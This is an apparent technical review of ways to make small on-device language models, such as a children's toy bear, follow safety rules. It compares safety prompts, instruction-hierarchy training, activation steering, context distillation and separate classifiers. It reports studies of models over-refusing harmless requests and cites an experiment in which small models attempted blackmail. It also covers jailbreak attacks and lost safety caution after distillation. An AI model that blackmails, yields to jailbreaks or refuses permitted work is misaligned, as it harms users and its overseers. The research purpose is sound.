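| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Explaining the instruction hierarchy in the prompt was nearly enough for the largest model. It barely helped the two smallest models, which improved considerably with training, so a developer can't expect such an explanation to fix a small model.

The improvement also carried over to safety, although the training tasks did not involve it. With safety rules in the system prompt, the trained Qwen3-4B did 18.6 percentage points better against a set of harmful jailbreak requests than the best untrained version. This suggests that the model learned something general about whose instructions to follow, beyond the formatting rules in its training tasks.

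The trained Qwen3-4B still mishandled about 43% of conflicts, and it has to write its reasoning before each answer. Gemma 4 E2B runs at 8 tokens a second on the hobbyist computer described earlier. At that speed, 200 tokens of reasoning would make the child wait 25 seconds for the bear to speak.

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues trained a model smaller than 3 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether the same training would work on the bear's 1-billion-parameter model.

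### Steering the model from inside

Some researchers intervene while the model runs instead of changing its weights. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for signs of conflict between the system prompt and the user inside Llama-3.1-8B, the least obedient model in their comparison. Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reply and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from them whether the reply would follow the system prompt or the user.

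The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the two messages reached 0.80, so the activations contained a good deal of extra information. The researchers point out that this alone is not surprising, because a model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere. The practical question is whether changing the activations changes the outcome.

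To test this, they fitted a separate probe for each of four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They averaged the directions of the four probes and added a multiple of the result to the activations at layer 12 while the model wrote its reply:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

With the strength α set to 7, the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530. By α = 10, the model was repeating itself badly. The gain was uneven, and in two of the eight arrangements of the conflicts the model still almost never followed the system prompt. The direction that best separated the two outcomes predicted compliance well but did little to control it, raising compliance only to 0.156 when the researchers added it instead.

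These results come from testing one model on four conflicts about format and style, the same four used to find the direction. Nobody has shown that the method would help the bear avoid violence.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, got larger gains by changing what the model stores about the prompt. As a model reads, it saves a set of numbers for each token, called a value vector, which it draws on when it writes. Their method has three steps:

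1. It estimates how strongly the system instruction and the user's conflicting instruction each affect the first token of the reply, separately for each attention head (one of the many parallel units that combine information from earlier text).
2. In heads where the user's instruction has more influence, it scales up the stored values for the system instruction and scales down those for the user's.
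3. The model then writes its reply as usual, at almost its normal speed.

On the conflicts that Geng and colleagues had designed, this raised obedience from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 14.2% to 83.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the software has to locate the conflicting instructions in the text before it can adjust them, and real users rarely word their conflicts as neatly as test designers do. With a simpler rule for locating them, one of Llama-3.1-8B's scores dropped from 79.2% to 49.0%.

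Another technique needs no access to activations. In classifier-free guidance, the software computes the scores for the next token twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

final score = score without prompt + γ × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

A γ of 1 produces the model's ordinary output, and a higher value gives the system prompt more influence. Mu and colleagues found that increasing γ raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on realistic assistants from 47.3% to 57.7%. Doing so added little once they had trained the model to obey system prompts, and it roughly doubles the computation for each token, which is a serious drawback on a battery-powered device.

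None of these conflict experiments used a model below 7 billion parameters. The closest evidence for a very small model is the French experiment described earlier, where extra attention to the system prompt helped a 0.5-billion-parameter model. However, no user in that experiment asked the model to use another language. Steering also requires control of the software that runs the model, which an app that relies on a phone's built-in model usually lacks.

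### Whether safety instructions reach deep enough

Some researchers doubt that a safety prompt can ever be a strong control. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much system prompts alter a model's internal computation. They gave 17 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same 100 questions with and without each of 20 system prompts. They compared each layer's activations with and without the prompt, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the two patterns match, and counted a layer as changed if its score fell below 0.95.

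| Type of system prompt | Average share of layers changed, 14 models of 1.5B to 14B |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Professional field | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal, such as "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety prompts and minimal ones was not statistically significant. Size made little difference. Safety prompts changed 9.1% of layers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.1% in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yet in the 14 smaller models, a probe identified the prompt type from the activations with 97.8% average accuracy. Usama and Chang conclude that models register a safety instruction without acting on it deeply, and that this helps explain why jailbreaks work.

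The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the questions were general, not harmful requests. A persona affects every sentence a model writes, but a rule against violence shouldn't change the answer to an ordinary factual question, so even an ideal safety prompt would produce much the same result on these questions. A small internal change can also have a large effect on behaviour. Usama and Chang cite earlier work which found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, and a shift along one direction could leave the overall pattern almost unchanged.

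Tests of behaviour are more informative. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a model the same size as the bear's, with and without a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests. The instruction reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 13.8%, but increased its refusals of harmless requests from 11.6% to 19.6%. Usama and Chang did not measure this model, so nobody knows how many of its layers changed.

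### Refusing more without judging better

That increase in false refusals points to the main objection to relying on system prompts. A stricter prompt may make a model more willing to refuse without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates the two effects:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

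c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) ÷ 2

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and FA (false alarms) is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28, while 20% and 10% become −0.84 and −1.28. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

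Suppose the bear refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Its d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and its c is 0.22. The manufacturer writes a stricter prompt, and the bear now refuses 90% of unsafe requests. If d′ is still 2.12, it must also refuse 20% of safe ones, and c has fallen to −0.22. Out of 1,000 requests, 20 of them unsafe, the bear now refuses two more unsafe requests and 98 more safe ones.

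In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found that real prompts mostly work this way. They tested 13 models, including the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano and hosted models such as GPT-6 Astra. They wrote system prompts for eight priorities, such as refusing, answering or asking for clarification, each at three levels of detail. The least detailed prompts only named the priority, the next stated when it applied, and the most detailed added what to do in doubtful cases.

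As the prompts became more detailed, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.35 and then 2.41. A model with those averages would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones under the vaguest prompts, and 80% and 5.8% under the most detailed. The choice of priority also affected c much more than d′. The choice of model affected d′ far more than either prompt detail or priority did.

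The measure counts only outright refusals. If a child asks for a story about a stabbing and the bear tells one about buried treasure instead, the bear has responded well but scores as though it had complied. The labels are also imperfect. An 8-billion-parameter model did the first round of labelling, and the final labels matched one person's for 69% of the 105 replies that person checked.

The same formulas apply to the Gemma 3 1B results if every reply that did not comply counts as a refusal. The safety sentence moved c from 0.28 to −0.12 but raised d′ only from 1.82 to 1.95. Most of its benefit therefore came from making the model more likely to refuse any request, as in the larger models.

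Dherin and colleagues then improved on this by using an optimiser to adjust the safety instruction. They measured how strongly the instruction acts on a given request by comparing the model's activations with and without it, at the last token before the reply. A value of 1 means little or no effect. The optimiser adjusted the instruction to raise this value on harmful requests and keep it near 1 on harmless ones, with a weight that set how much the harmless requests counted. At low weights, the model complied with fewer than 2% of harmful requests but refused over half of the harmless ones. At some intermediate weights, both kinds of error fell.

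The best optimised instruction reduced compliance with harmful requests by a further 3.9 percentage points and false refusals by 4.0. By the same calculation, d′ rose to about 2.30 and c hardly changed, so the model had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers chose this instruction because it performed best of several on the test data, so the true gain may be smaller. They also report replicating the main pattern on Gemma 3 4B.

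The improved instruction, however, consists of numbers that the optimiser fed directly into the model, and it doesn't correspond to any text. When the researchers restricted the optimiser to fairly readable words, the best result began "Do not respond to a request that involves I'm sorry to learn about". It reduced harmful compliance by 3.0 points without a clear change in false refusals. A manufacturer could use such an instruction, but nobody could learn the product's rules by reading it, and being able to do so was one of the main reasons for preferring a prompt.

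Training may be a better way to improve judgement, given how much d′ varies between models. GPT-5-Mini became safer after obedience training without becoming less helpful, and a greater willingness to refuse would not explain that result. But GPT-5-Mini is a capable model that probably already understood what its safety policy covered, whereas a 1-billion-parameter model may not. Obedience training is more promising for the bear's rule against asking for an address, which takes little judgement to apply, than for its rule against violence, which requires the model to distinguish a pirate's sword fight from a stabbing.

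Obedience also helps whoever writes the system prompt, including people who want to misuse the model. In the blackmail experiment described earlier, adding three lines made some small models far more likely to attempt blackmail. The older brother would find it harder to talk a more obedient bear out of following its instructions, but anyone who could open the bear up and replace those instructions could misuse it more easily.

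## The case for training safe behaviour into the weights

Training safe behaviour into the weights makes a model less dependent on its system prompt. If training has made the toy bear likely to end a pirate story with shared treasure instead of a stabbing, it matters less that its model gives system prompts little weight, or that their influence fades during a long reply. The conversation also contains no rule for the older brother to argue with, though he can try other tricks.

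Training safe behaviour into the weights changes their values but not their number, so the model needs the same memory and generates text at the same speed. A long system prompt takes up extra memory and can delay the first reply.

Small models already have some safety training. A company that wants more, or wants its own rules, can train the model further on examples of safe replies, a larger model's output, or the model's own behaviour under a good prompt.

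### Safe examples and larger teachers

Safety fine-tuning applies the supervised training described earlier to requests that the model handles badly, each paired with a good reply. Developers also need to include harmless requests with helpful replies, especially requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The bear's best reply is often a gentler story rather than a refusal, so its training examples would have to include such stories.

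Writing thousands of replies by hand is slow, so developers often use knowledge distillation, in which a larger model (the teacher) writes the replies and the small model (the student) learns to imitate them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, used it to teach safety reasoning to models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters:

1. They gave the teacher 10,000 requests designed to get around a model's safety training, each with a written policy for that kind of harm. The teacher reasoned about the policy and then answered.
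2. A safety classifier checked the answers, and the researchers discarded the harmful ones.
3. The student trained on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy, so it had to learn to apply the policy without seeing it.

The student then reasoned at length about nearly every request, even harmless ones, which is a serious drawback on a slow device. Shi and colleagues therefore trained it again on a mixture of examples that taught it to reason about the kinds of tricks that had fooled the original model, and to respond to ordinary requests and plainly harmful ones without reasoning first. They report up to 17% fewer successful attacks than with ordinary refusal training, and up to 90% less overhead than with a model that always reasons.

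A 1.5-billion-parameter student model learned more from smaller reasoning models than from larger ones, perhaps because it could not follow the larger models' more complex reasoning. But a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak, even after the researchers removed its harmful answers, so they settled on one with 14 billion parameters.

### Training a prompt into the model

Context distillation starts from a system prompt that works and trains the model to behave the same way without it. The teacher receives the prompt s and a request x, while the student receives only x. Training minimises the average difference between the two models' predictions for the next token:

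loss = average over requests x of KL(teacher given s and x ‖ student given x)

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × ln(P(token) ÷ Q(token))

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose someone asks for help with a burglary, and only two first words are possible. With the prompt, the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and "Sure" 10%. Without it, the student gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or about 1.15, and training reduces it by making the student more likely to say "Sorry".

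If the model ignores the prompt, however, the teacher also gives "Sorry" 20% and "Sure" 80%. The divergence is then zero from the start, so training changes nothing.

Askell and colleagues described context distillation in 2021. Snell, Klein and Zhong developed it in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), where teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in the text they receive. In these early versions, the teacher wrote replies and the student imitated them. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the student write the replies instead. The teacher, which has the prompt, computes how likely it would have been to choose each token, and training moves the student towards those probabilities. Training therefore corrects the student's own mistakes.

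Ye and colleagues tested both versions with a prompt for recognising harmful text. Llama 3.2 3B labelled 30.7% of examples correctly without the prompt and 69.5% with it. After either kind of distillation, it scored about 83% without the prompt, well above its teacher. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the right format. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.8% for the same model before training and 73.8% after, on almost the same test. Neither result shows whether the model would refuse to write harmful text.

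### How obedient the teacher has to be

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, applied the method to refusals in models as small as 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, they measured the "teacher flip rate" of several prompts, which is how often each prompt turned the model's unsafe reply to a harmful request into a safe one. They then used three of the prompts to train Qwen3-0.6B, with only 96 harmful requests and between 96 and 960 harmless ones.

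| Prompt given to the teacher | Teacher flip rate | Harmful replies after training (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused after training (WildBenign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11.0% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| Stronger | 71.3% | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 5.1% | 23.5% |

The weak prompt told the model to be responsible and never comply with harmful prompts, but the model mostly ignored it, and the student learned little. The same ordering held for two other models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues say that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but in these results both effective prompts produced far more false refusals than the weak one. False refusals also varied widely with the number of harmless examples.

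The strongest prompt began by stating that the request was harmful and that the model's "only allowed action is to refuse". For harmless requests, the teacher was instead told that the request was safe and that it must answer. *EOPSA* (2026) uses a similar pair of instructions, but the one for harmful requests is gentler and lets the model offer safe, constructive guidance.

The teacher therefore doesn't have to judge the requests, because they are already labelled. It only has to follow a specific instruction, and small models follow those much better than vague ones. The bear's model might fail to follow "avoid violence" but follow "tell a sword-fight story in which nobody gets hurt". The manufacturer could give the model instructions like this for thousands of labelled requests, then train it to respond the same way without them. The student still has to learn from the examples which requests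 need a gentler story.

If the small model can't follow even a specific instruction, a larger model can be the teacher. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from a prompted 7-billion-parameter one. Comparing the two models' probabilities token by token is simplest when they share a vocabulary, so the teacher usually comes from the same model family.

Fu and colleagues also compared their method with two alternatives on the same set of requests. In one, the student imitated replies by a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the other, it imitated its own refusals, written under a prompt.

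| Model and training | Harmful replies, average of three tests | Harmless requests refused, average of two tests | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 65.9% | 1.7% | 51.7 |
| Imitating the 70B model | 46.7% | 2.5% | 39.1 |
| Imitating its own prompted replies | 19.0% | 14.8% | 44.3 |
| Token-by-token correction | 15.4% | 6.4% | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 49.2% | 0.2% | 71.4 |
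| Imitating the 70B model | 40.5% | 1.3% | 66.3 |
| Imitating its own prompted replies | 13.8% | 4.6% | 67.8 |
| Token-by-token correction | 3.9% | 11.9% | 72.0 |

Imitating the large model harmed reasoning the most and improved safety the least. Token-by-token correction may do better because it changes less. In Qwen3-0.6B, the safety prompt mainly affected the first ten or so tokens of a reply, which determine whether the model refuses or complies. Imitation trains every token equally, including hundreds that have little to do with safety.

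### Whether safety comes along with skill

Many small models learn their skills through distillation from larger ones, but they often don't pick up the larger model's caution. Fu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, which learned to reason from the much larger R1, gave harmful replies to 88.2% of HarmBench requests. They did not test the model as it was before distillation, so the figure doesn't show whether distillation removed any caution.

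In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from larger models in the same families, using a standard set of harmless instructions. The teachers and students all had safety training already. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests before and after distillation, on the test where its compliance rose most.

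| Student and test | Before | Distilled with chat template | Distilled without chat template | Same data and chat template, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

The last column suggests the teacher isn't the main problem. Gemma and Qwen lost as much of their caution when they trained on the same harmless examples without a teacher, and only Llama did clearly worse with one.

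Leaving out the chat template preserved Gemma's and Qwen's refusals but lost most of the improvement in instruction following that the training was meant to produce. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage to refusals mainly to the student's use of the template. Their figures for Gemma don't fit that explanation well, since compliance reached 51.4% when both teacher and student used the template but only 18.3% when just the student did.

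Distillation can also change a model's caution unevenly. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models produced stereotypes in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, against 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models, and were slightly more toxic. They refused too many harmless questions about ethics, yet declined only 8.2% of questions about events after their training data ended. But in one privacy test, they leaked much less private information, 5.1% against 22.4%.

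Even a teacher chosen for its safety can make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini, which attackers could get past only 3.1% of the time, and the students became less safe. The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's few weaknesses, but ordinary forgetting could also explain the result, as it could for Gemma and Qwen.

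A manufacturer that checks its training examples for harmful content could still pass a teacher model's weakened refusals on to its student. This could happen through subliminal learning, a 2025 finding in which a student picks up its teacher's hidden traits from data that has nothing to do with them. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on that finding.

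Students don't copy all of their teacher's faults, though. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher altered so heavily that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming noticeably more reluctant to answer harmless ones. Whether safety carries over seems to depend more on the examples and the training method than on how safe the teacher is, so a developer has to test the student itself.

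### Whether the smallest Gemma is safer

Small models are not always less safe than large ones. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on newly written harmful requests, which could not have been in any model's training data. Within the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model gave the fewest unsafe replies.

| Gemma 3 size | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
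|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| 4B | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| 27B | 14.5% | 0.3% |

The larger models often opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. The 1B model more often simply refused.

The 1B model also refused about ten times as many harmless requests as the 27B model, which suggests that it refuses more readily rather than being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The signal detection formulas from the previous section support this, if every safe reply counts as a refusal. The 1B model has a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of 0.1, while the 27B model has a d′ of 3.8 and a c of 0.8. The larger model therefore separates harmful from harmless requests at least as well but has a higher threshold for refusing. The difference in d′ is uncertain because the 27B model refused only about 2 of the 684 harmless requests.

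Some of the 1B model's replies may also have been safe because the model lacked the knowledge to give harmful help. Given a request for ways to word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators would not remove them, the 27B model explained specific ways to evade the filters. The 1B model didn't refuse, but its reply was counted as safe because its advice was too general to help anyone evade them.

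The 1B model stops behaving safely when a request doesn't sound harmful. When Deniz and colleagues asked models to paraphrase medical and legal documents, it repeated the private details 98.1% of the time. The bear's rule about addresses has the same problem, because "Where do you live?" is a friendly question in most conversations.

The exact rates deserve little weight. *SSP-Bench* gives the 27B model a safe-reply rate of 85.5% in its main results but only 13.5% in a separate comparison of two automatic judges, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Dherin and colleagues used different requests and found that the 1B model complied with 26.5% of harmful ones, about four times the rate here.

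How a model is trained probably matters more than its size. Qwen3.5 4B gave unsafe replies to 1.4% of the harmful requests, and the larger models in its family did about as well. But the 4B model also refused 21.3% of the harmless requests. Across all the models, those that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

### Prompting against tuning

Few people have directly compared safety prompts with safety training. One experimenter did so using two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1: RealSafe-R1, which had extra safety training, and a model with little safety training that was given various safety prompts. The experimenter tested them on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and repeated the test three times with fresh samples.

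The best prompts brought the untuned model's refusals of harmful requests to within about 5% of RealSafe's. RealSafe refused nearly all of the hardest harmless requests, while the prompted model refused about half as many. On easier borderline requests, the prompted model refused a fifth to a tenth as many as RealSafe.

Prompting did clearly better in this comparison, but the models differed in more than their safety training. One was built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, which their makers had trained to behave differently. The results also varied considerably between the three runs.

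RealSafe's training data may explain most of its over-refusal. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15,000 examples, including roughly 10,000 openly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. That leaves few, if any, harmless requests, which teach a model when not to refuse. The experiment is therefore better evidence against training almost entirely on harmful requests than against safety training in general. Its result also may not apply to the bear, because an 8-billion-parameter model is more likely to act on a safety prompt than a 1-billion-parameter one.

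### Refusing everything outside the job

A company with a narrow product can train the model to do its job and refuse everything else, so the company doesn't have to list every kind of harm. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this, including ordinary fine-tuning, preference training and circuit breakers. Circuit breakers alter the model's internal activations for unwanted requests so much that it can no longer produce a useful reply.

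The table shows results for Mistral 7B in two jobs. Unfamiliar tasks are of a kind that did not appear in training, either as part of the job or as something to refuse.

| Method | Language job: own tasks refused | Language job: unfamiliar tasks refused | Maths and programming job: own tasks refused | Maths and programming job: unfamiliar tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
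| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |

After every kind of training, the model refused at least 95% of the off-topic tasks that resembled its training examples, but it was much worse at refusing unfamiliar ones. In the language job, the fine-tuned model refused even fewer unfamiliar tasks than the model with only a prompt, though the results varied enough that the difference may be due to chance. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to refuse particular kinds of task rather than what its job was.

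More variety in the examples helped a great deal. Quantity mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when a developer can collect a wide range of off-topic requests. Circuit breakers worked better when the range was narrow, but small changes in the training settings could make them ineffective.

In a comparison of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones generally did better. All the trained models kept their system prompt during the tests, so the experiment shows that training can reinforce a prompt but doesn't show whether it can replace one. A toy bear is a hard case for this approach because a child's conversation can move to almost any subject and still be within the toy's intended use.

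### Changing a policy after training

Training can weaken some of a model's other skills, as it did with Qwen3-0.6B, and training for one purpose can undo training for another. When Wang and colleagues distilled a medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B, the model's ability to recognise harmful text declined as training went on.

To change a rule in the weights, the manufacturer has to collect new examples, retrain the model, check that nothing else has broken and send out the result. A prompt is easier to change, but this advantage is smaller for an offline toy, which needs an update either way. The bear's prompt update would still be much smaller, at a few kilobytes compared with half a gigabyte for its weights.

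Adapters reduce that difference. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model while leaving the original weights alone. The most common kind, LoRA, represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin ones:

new weights = original weights + B × A

A grid of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million weights. If B and A each have a short side of 16 numbers, as in Yunis and colleagues' experiments, together they have 65,536 weights, or 1.6% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the bear's whole model would be about 30 MB at 16 bits per weight. The manufacturer could send out a new policy as an adapter, or supply one adapter for toddlers and another for older children.

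An even smaller option is a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers like Dherin and colleagues' optimised instruction. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains soft prompts to reproduce the behaviour of a model with a separate safety classifier attached. The soft prompts added less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation, while running the classifier roughly doubled both. They also balanced safety and usefulness better than LoRA adapters.

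People can't read an adapter or a soft prompt, so they could only learn the bear's policy by testing it. An adapter can also damage a model's safety as easily as full retraining can. Budathoki and colleagues trained their student models with LoRA, at half the width in the example above, and this more than tripled one model's compliance with harmful requests. If the manufacturer adds an adapter to make the bear better at riddles, it has to test the bear's safety again.

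Keeping the old prompt as a precaution can also make a model perform worse. Wang and colleagues distilled a medical prompt into Llama 3.2 3B, which then answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the prompt. When they put the same prompt back, accuracy fell to 65.3%. Standard context distillation never trains the student with the prompt present, so nothing keeps its behaviour stable when the prompt returns. Adding a training step that penalised differences between the model's behaviour with and without the prompt raised accuracy with the prompt to 75.3%. The problem didn't appear in every case, and the same model recognised harmful text slightly better with its safety prompt restored. But a developer who adds a system prompt to a model someone else trained this way can't know in advance whether it will help or hurt.

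## The case for a separate safety classifier on the device

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Ordinary software then handles the text according to its label. This check works whether or not the device's main model follows its system prompt, and the manufacturer can change a rule without retraining the main model.

The argument for a separate classifier is that labelling text is easier than holding a conversation, so a model that only labels text can be very small and still accurate. Gemma 4 E2B, for example, rejected 95% of out-of-scope queries when sorting queries was its only task. A manufacturer can also change the main model and keep the classifier, or replace the classifier without affecting how the bear tells stories. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes this as a practical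 advantage at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where developers can quickly retrain a classifier if a new kind of misuse appears.

### Categories, examples and a threshold

The developer first decides which harms the classifier should look for. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for ordinary computer processors. They merged the 12 hazards in a public industry standard into seven categories, partly because some hazards had too few public training examples.

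The wording of a category determines what the classifier can catch. Their physical-harm category covers instructions for violent acts, so a story in which a pirate stabs somebody falls outside it. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines violence to include depictions of it, so that classifier might also block a harmless sword fight. Both classifiers have a category for disclosing personal information, but neither category mentions a toy that asks a child for her address. A ready-made classifier applies its developer's rules, so the bear would need its own categories and examples.

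The next step is to collect labelled examples. da Cruz Filho and colleagues gathered about 97,000 requests from 24 public datasets and had Llama Guard 3 8B, a large classifier from Meta, label them. The labelling took about eight hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. About two-thirds of the requests were safe and only around 1,300 concerned self-harm, so the researchers gave the rarer categories extra weight in training. This raised the share of unsafe requests that a small test network caught from 26% to 49%.

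The Qwen team trained its model on 1.19 million examples. Some came in pairs with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the word "make" with unsafe requests.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold. A typical classifier computes a number x for each category and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

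The software blocks the text if any score reaches the threshold, which is often 0.5. A developer can trade misses against false alarms by changing the threshold, without retraining anything.

Changing the threshold can't fix a poorly defined category. All the models that da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested, including the 8-billion-parameter one, caught only about 14% of harmful advice. The researchers attribute this to their own definition of the category, since harmful advice often reads like ordinary advice.

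### Checking the request, the reply or each word

A classifier that checks the request can block it before the main model runs. Only a check on the reply can catch a harmful answer to a harmless request, such as a toy bear describing a stabbing when asked for a pirate story.

Checking a finished reply gives the classifier the most context, but it makes the user wait. If the bear generated a 160-token story at 8 tokens a second, the child would hear nothing for 20 seconds.

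A streaming classifier labels the reply as the main model writes it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes one that labels each new token and flags the reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, which prevents some false alarms. To find where each unsafe training reply became unsafe, the team cut it off after each token, had several models continue it, and looked for the point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline. A large model then confirmed that the text up to that point was already unsafe.

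The team tested the streaming version on 813 replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In nearly 86% of them, the first token it flagged fell within that sentence. The bear could therefore hold back one sentence at a time, and the child would wait about two seconds for a 15-token sentence instead of 20 seconds for the whole story. Streaming lowers accuracy by about two points on average, because the classifier has to judge a reply before seeing how it ends. The classifier also has to process every token the main model writes, so the two compete for the same processor.

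### Encoders and generative classifiers

Most classifiers are either encoders or generative models. An encoder reads the text once and outputs a score for every category. A generative classifier is a language model trained to write a short verdict, such as "unsafe" followed by a category number.

Many generative classifiers read the list of forbidden categories as part of their input, so in principle a developer can change the policy by editing that list. But this again relies on a small model following written instructions.

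da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained both kinds on the same labels and tested them on 5,761 harmful requests and 600 harmless ones, many of which resembled harmful ones.

| Classifier | Parameters | Harmful requests caught | False alarm rate | Typical time on a desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (encoder) | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (generative) | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms, in an 8-bit version |
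| Llama Guard 3 8B (generative) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | not measured |

The researchers prefer the encoder because it is about five times faster and catches more harmful requests. But it catches more because it blocks more readily. It is slightly worse than both generative models at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 2.0 compared with about 2.3, by the signal detection formulas used earlier for system prompts. The table shows results for the full-precision version of the small generative model. The 8-bit version was somewhat less accurate, so part of that model's advantage may disappear on a device.

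All three let through about a quarter of the harmful requests. But the half-billion-parameter model did about as well as the model 16 times its size that had labelled its training data. This is good evidence that a small model can do a narrow job well.

### LiteLMGuard on Android phones

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier on actual phones. The classifier checks only the request. If it labels a request as not "answerable", the app shows a refusal and doesn't send the request to the main model.

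For training data, the researchers asked GPT-4o for 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it could not for each of 61 kinds of harm, 2,440 in all. The labels therefore reflect GPT-4o's predictions of what it would refuse. ELECTRA, a small encoder with about 15 million parameters, was the best of the seven classifiers they trained and labelled 97.75% of the held-out prompts correctly.

The researchers also report a true-positive rate of 98.39% and a true-negative rate of 97.08%, but they don't say which class is positive. The percentages fit a test of 488 prompts, with 4 mistakes among 248 positive prompts and 7 among 240 negative ones. Since the dataset labels answerable prompts YES and the others NO, "positive" probably means answerable. If so, the classifier let through 98.39% of harmless prompts and missed 2.9% of harmful ones. Anyone who read the true-positive rate as the share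 of harmful prompts caught would think the classifier slightly safer than it is.

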